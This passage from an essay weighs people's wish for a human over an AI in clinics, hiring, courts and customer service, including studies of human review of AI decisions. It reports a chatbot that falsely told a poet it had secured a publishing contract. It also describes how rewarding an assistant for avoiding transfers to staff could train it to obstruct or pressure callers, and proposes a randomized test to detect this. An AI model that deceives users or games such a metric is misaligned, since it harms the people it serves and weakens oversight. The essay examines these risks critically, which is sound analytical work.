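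The argument therefore gives very little weight to a wish for a human radiologist, and much more to keeping people in posts where they can refuse an order, such as judges, police officers and benefits officials. It also doesn't depend on the preferences of the people affected by a decision. If human officials keep a state responsive, that is a reason to employ them even when most claimants would prefer a machine.

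### The people who do the work

The radiologist has interests too. In *Beyond outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2005) say that people get procedural utility from activities they value for their own sake, as well as from institutions and the way others treat them. Frey and colleagues report that self-employed people are more satisfied with their work than employees, even after adjusting for pay and hours, apparently because nobody gives them orders. A radiologist who used to make diagnoses and now approves the software's might keep her salary but lose much of what she liked about the job.

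Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how much weight people give to this. They asked 800 US adults to act as managers and assign projects either to an AI or to a human worker. For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the human would be, and how much the human would enjoy it compared with her usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. From their choices, Collins and colleagues calculated

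exchange rate = weight on a point of accuracy / weight on a point of enjoyment.

In the first experiment, with 200 of the participants, each percentage point of accuracy the human lacked was offset by 3.46 points of enjoyment. She could be 10 percentage points less accurate and still be as likely to get the project if she enjoyed it about 35 points more. Participants gave more weight to sparing her an unpleasant project than to giving her a pleasant one.

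In the second experiment, with the other 600, the rate rose from 2.96 for low-stakes projects to 6.11 for high-stakes ones. The doctors in the invented clinic are five percentage points less accurate than the software. At these rates, their enjoyment would have to be about 15 points higher to make up for that if the stakes were low, and about 31 points higher if the stakes were high.

These participants weren't managers, and no real worker or customer was affected by their choices. Collins and colleagues also don't claim that managers ought to choose this way. The higher rate at high stakes seems right, because the errors harm other people. A copywriter's pleasure in her work may be a good reason to accept slightly duller adverts, but a hospital shouldn't accept a missed tumour because a radiologist enjoys reading scans, especially when it could give her other interesting work or pay her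 more.

AI systems may increasingly assign the work themselves. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models and found that the stakes affected most models' priorities far more than people's. On low-stakes projects, 17 models gave more weight to the worker's enjoyment than people did, and on high-stakes projects 19 gave it less. For five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy when the stakes were high. If a hospital let one of these models draw up its rota, the model could therefore treat staff quite differently from how a human manager would, even if nobody had decided that it should.

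Human processes aren't always in workers' interests. Some of the work that people want a human to do is tiring or upsetting, and the widower can only talk to a person at three in the morning if someone is working then. If the worker hates the night shift, her dislike should be counted in c.

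## Giving the preference effect in services and in AI behaviour

A clinic that decides to respect some patients' preference for a doctor over software still has to settle who reads which scan, how patients ask for a doctor, and what its booking assistant tells them. A patient may be entitled to a doctor but never hear about it, or may get a doctor who approves whatever the software found.

### Choosing an arrangement

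Most services can choose among five arrangements. The table assumes that the AI makes fewer errors than the people it would replace.

| Arrangement | What it can give people | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A human does the work unless someone asks for the AI | Voice, answerability and care | More errors and longer queues |
| The AI does the work unless someone opts out | Accuracy for most people; voice, answerability and care for those who opt out | People don't know they can opt out, or they lose something by doing so |
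| The AI decides and a human hears appeals | Accuracy, plus voice and answerability for those who appeal | The harm comes before the hearing, and many people with a good case never appeal |
| The AI suggests and a human decides | All four, if the human studies the case and deals with the person | The human approves whatever the AI suggests |
| The AI works alone | Accuracy, and some voice if it responds to reasons | Nobody can explain or reverse a decision, and no person cares about the case |

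The builder could get most of what he wants from an appeal to a person with the power to change the award, provided he doesn't have to pay until the appeal is over. A benefits claimant whose payments stop while she appeals is much worse off. Neither appeals nor human review would help the widower, because a volunteer who approves a chatbot's message before it goes out has hardly thought about his wife. He needs a person to write to him, either by default or when he opts out of the chatbot. The patient may need both software to read her scan and a doctor to tell her the result.

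The default matters because many people accept whatever a service offers first. In the invented clinic, doctors are wrong in 15% of cases and software in 10%, and 400 of 1,000 patients still want a doctor after learning this. Suppose half of all patients accept the default, whatever they prefer. If the default is a doctor, 300 patients who would have chosen the software see a doctor, and the clinic can expect 15 extra errors. If the default is software, 200 patients who want a doctor don't get one. The clinic could avoid both problems by asking every patient which they want when they book.

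An AI system working alone can seem fairer if it explains its decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions such as whether a three-year-old gets a place at a bilingual nursery. Some participants saw no reason for the decision, and others saw only a reference to the regulations or a list of criteria. The rest saw how the criteria applied to the family, or what would have had to be different for another result. These case-specific explanations raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. A parent who gets such an explanation knows what to dispute, but still needs someone who can reconsider the decision.

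### When the reviewer only approves

Having the AI suggest and a human decide is the most tempting arrangement because it seems to satisfy everyone and can cost very little. HKU Law's *Benjamin Chen et al on Mitigating the Judicial Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026) summarises two further experiments, with 7,651 participants, by several of the researchers behind the earlier experiments on AI judges. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely looked at it. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. A court could therefore win most people's approval by having a judge sign off on recommendations after almost no review. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

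Green (2021), who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies ask for. As a result, the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for harm.

Human reviewers can make predictions less accurate even when they make an effort. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, paid 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants received a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, and the two were almost identical. Some had to submit the prediction unchanged. Others could change it and did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just approving what they saw. But the average error rose from 17.4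 percentiles to 18.0. Participants changed the worst predictions slightly less often than the others (60% of the time versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

That loss of accuracy is small, and these reviewers had no special expertise. They also saw only the information the model had used, and nobody could have told from a pupil's profile that she would do far better than it suggested. Review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, as when an arbitrator has read the customer's email about the staircase and the AI never received it.

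Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she spoils:

final error rate = AI error rate × share of errors she misses + (1 − AI error rate) × share of correct decisions she spoils.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a human reviewer misses 70% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5%, slightly higher than the AI's own 10%. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 2% of cases and the reviewer works as before, the final rate is 6.3%, more than three times the AI's own. To avoid adding errors overall, she could wrongly change no more than about 0.6% of its correct decisions. As AI improves, the case for human review has to rest less on accuracy and more on answerability and voice, which a reviewer who only approves decisions does not provide.

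Reviewers may be worst at catching the mistakes that hurt the people being decided about. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could see from a list of which answers were correct. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had.

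When teachers were shown a grade that was too low, their own grades differed from the fair one by an average of about 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the low grade, and about 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the AI label made the error 22% larger. When the grade shown was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers on average thought less of the AI grader than of the colleague, so general scepticism about AI wasn't enough to prevent the larger errors. Officials in a benefits office could similarly correct software when it pays too much but let its wrongful refusals stand.

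Experts may be less likely to defer too much to automated advice in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people deferring too much and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had little reason to check the advice. A radiologist might therefore check software's advice more carefully than these experiments suggest. But the Greek teachers were experts doing a familiar task, although no real pupil's grade depended on their answers.

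The order of work also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own. The American service in which AI drafts awards could therefore have arbitrators write down their view before opening the draft. That would take much longer than approving drafts, and the service exists partly to save that time.

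Warnings take fewer resources to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who were told that the AI could be wrong said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than catching a particular one.

A clinic can test whether its reviewers are checking results by slipping scans with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. If a doctor has changed none of the last 1,000 results, either the software is nearly perfect or she isn't checking, and the planted errors will show which. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they use an algorithm. They would have to justify using one at all, show that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review and approval.

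### What it costs to ask for a person

People can also lose something by using an opt-out. In *Choice as Signal*, Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi study what employers can learn from an applicant's choice between a human and an AI interviewer. They built a model with data from the Philippine hiring experiment, in which applicants who chose the AI had scored lower on the language test.

According to Chicago Booth, the results depend on how employers use applicants' choice of interviewer and whether applicants know. If employers ignore the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer will show them at their best. Employers then hire more people, including more who don't suit the job, so workers gain and employers lose. If employers secretly use the choice, they hire more accurately, which benefits stronger applicants and hurts weaker ones. If everyone knows that the choice counts, employers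 and stronger applicants gain slightly, but weaker applicants are still worse off than if employers had assigned interviewers at random.

An invented example shows how the inference works. Suppose 100 applicants are strong and 100 are weak, and 74 of the strong and 82 of the weak choose the AI. Someone who chose the AI then has a 47% chance of being strong (74/156), and someone who chose a human has a 59% chance (26/44). An employer who knows this will mark down everyone who chose the AI, including a strong applicant who only wanted to finish before her night shift.

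In other services, the inference could count against people who ask for a human. A benefits office might suspect that a claimant who avoids the software is hiding something, or an insurer might expect a patient who insists on a doctor to be expensive. If people hear about this, those with the most to lose will stop asking, and the low number of requests will look like evidence that nobody wants a human.

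Opting out should therefore carry no penalty, and nobody should draw conclusions about people who do it. The simplest safeguard is to hide who opted out from whoever makes the decision. This is difficult in hiring, where recruiters can tell from an interview whether a person or an AI conducted it, so an employer would also have to check whether applicants who opted out did worse than similar applicants who didn't.

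The human option shouldn't involve a punitive delay either. A patient may have to wait because the clinic's doctors are treating sicker people, and she can weigh that wait when she chooses. The wait is punitive if the clinic could easily shorten it but keeps it long to discourage requests. Publishing the waiting time for both options, and the reason for any difference, would make a punitive delay harder to hide.

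In the model, banning employers from using the information leaves them worse off, so those that offer a choice voluntarily might withdraw it. Jabarian and Reshidi's work suggests random assignment as another way to protect weaker applicants, since applicants who don't choose reveal nothing about themselves by choosing. That might be acceptable for a first job interview, but it would be strange to decide at random whether a person or a chatbot consoles the widower. In their simulations, combining human and AI screening did best overall. If every applicant gets both, the employer again can't infer anything from an applicant's choice, but has to pay for both.

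### Legal routes to a person

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a right to request an alternative to automated assessment can give people little protection. The law, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the nation, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must have the tools audited for bias and notify candidates before using them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the law doesn't require employers to provide an alternative process. If an employer refuses a candidate's request to be assessed by a person, she has to accept the automated assessment or give up on the job.

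Local Law 144 has been in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), but the city has enforced it poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and checked compliance. By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale told businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement of the laws the agency oversees. Stricter enforcement would produce more notices and audits, but it wouldn't give candidates a right to a human interviewer.

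According to Cunningham and Witt, Illinois has also required employers to tell people about AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, under amendments to its Human Rights Act that ban the discriminatory use of AI in those decisions.

Telling people that AI is involved affects what they do. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. Participation was no lower when the researchers didn't say who did the matching than when they said humans did. Like the patients who read unlabelled messages, these jobseekers may have assumed that a person was involved. Notice corrects that assumption, but if there is no alternative, people who want a person can only leave. The risk of losing them also gives employers a reason to keep their notices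 vague.

Some consumer laws require more. Under a 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, a company that uses a chatbot or similar tool must let customers deal with a person if they ask to before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Member states had to apply these rules from June 2026. In December 2025 Spain passed a customer service law that stops large companies from relying on automated answering alone. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers certain decisions about people, these rights cover contact with a company.

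A right to reach a person can still fail if that person has no authority. When an insurer's software rejects a customer's claim, an employee who can only read the rejection aloud might offer her sympathy but can't answer for the decision.

### How an AI system should treat the wish for a person

The way an AI assistant talks can undermine a good opt-out. Suppose a patient asks for a doctor to read her scan. The assistant asks if she is sure, mentions that the software is more accurate, offers her an appointment tomorrow and asks again. Each message may be true and polite, but by the fourth she may give in because she is tired.

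Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, forbids Claude to deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human. It also says Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, even if the business running the service would prefer it to. But the widower won't ask whether "Ruth" is a person if he has never doubted it, so a service that gives its chatbot a human name should tell users it is an AI before they start to write.

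The constitution also requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This matters most when an AI has caused the problem. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, said it had negotiated a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

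People should be able to reach a person without having to travel far. An assistant can pass on a request for a person and summarise the problem so that the user doesn't have to explain it twice. If the company has nobody available, the assistant can say so plainly instead of offering more of its own help.

When the patient asks whether a doctor would be better, the assistant should give her comparable facts about both options. An assistant that mentions only the doctors' misses is arguing for the software, which may also be cheaper for the clinic. If she hasn't asked but says she wants a doctor because doctors miss fewer tumours, the assistant should correct her once. If she wants a person to be accountable for the reading, repeating the error rates only pressures her.

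Companies can train an assistant to apply such pressure without meaning to. Suppose a company rewards its assistant for every conversation that ends without a transfer to staff, and 40 of 100 callers initially want a person. The assistant could cut transfers from 40 to 20 by solving more callers' problems, by making transfers tedious, or by being so pleasant to talk to that callers no longer want a person. All three methods raise the score equally, so training can reinforce any of them.

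The company could tell them apart by giving some callers, chosen at random, an immediate and obvious way to reach a person. If most of them still choose the assistant, it is probably serving them well. If they switch to a person far more often than other callers do, the low number of transfers among those other callers came from obstruction. This test wouldn't detect slower changes in what people want, such as the greater desire for AI companionship that followed a month of conversations with a relationship-seeking AI. To detect those, the company would have to ask people what they want before they start using the assistant and again months later, and compare them with people who used a more reserved version.

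Ji offers a way to think about these slower changes, using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new course of life, being converted to it and drifting into it. Someone who opts faces the decision and makes it her own, while someone who drifts is led by habit or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting, even when people have many options. The widower might write to a chatbot every night for a year without ever deciding to replace his friends with it, and the company's records would show 365 free choices. Ji's argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often this happens. Drifting also isn't necessarily bad for him, since Ji accepts that people can be happy in lives they drifted into.

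Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. It says that when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping the person find other sources of support. The October 2025 revision of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models to support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, so tests are needed to show whether they do.

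The appeal to reflection is hard to apply to the widower, because a year with the chatbot may have changed the values he would use to reflect. A rule about the chatbot's conduct is easier to apply. The chatbot can be good company and answer at three in the morning, but it shouldn't try to make him prefer it to people. If he mentions that his sister has invited him for Sunday lunch, it should encourage him to go.

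### When waiting for a person is dangerous

At two in the morning, a woman tells a health service's AI that her calf is swollen and she is short of breath. She wants to speak to a doctor, but none is free until eight. She may have a blood clot in her lung, so the AI should tell her to call an ambulance at once. It can respect her wish for a person without withholding urgent information until one is available. Here, calling an ambulance is the quickest way to reach both treatment and a person. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever a business has told it to do.

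The conflict is harder to avoid if she is already in a remote clinic, where software can read her scan immediately but the radiologist won't be available for six hours. Suppose that one in 50 people with her symptoms and test results has a dangerous clot, and that waiting raises the chance that the clot is fatal from 5% to 15% (these figures are invented). Waiting then adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, to her risk of death. Most people would want to know that before insisting on a radiologist.

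The AI should give her that figure and say how uncertain it is. Telling her "you could die if you wait" would be true but misleading, because she could also die if she doesn't wait. The constitution rules out manipulating users with false urgency, and real urgency doesn't justify exaggeration. A patient who later discovers that the AI frightened her into agreeing will have good reason to distrust the next warning.

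The AI should also ask what she wants from the radiologist. If she wants someone to be responsible for the result, the software can read the scan now, the doctor on duty can act on its reading, and the radiologist can check it at eight. If she objects to any use of software, the clinic should accept her refusal, as it would accept her refusal of a blood transfusion, provided that she understands the risk and is able to decide. It should watch her closely while she waits, tell her which symptoms would make waiting more dangerous, and let her change her mind at any point.

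Her refusal carries much less weight if she is too confused to understand the risk, or if the patient is her six-year-old son. But the AI should alert the doctor on duty rather than settle the matter alone. The doctor can judge whether the woman is able to decide, and has the legal authority to act if she isn't.

If this happens often, the clinic should arrange for a radiologist elsewhere to read urgent scans at night. If it could do that at reasonable cost and hasn't, it is partly responsible for her having to choose between software and a dangerous wait.
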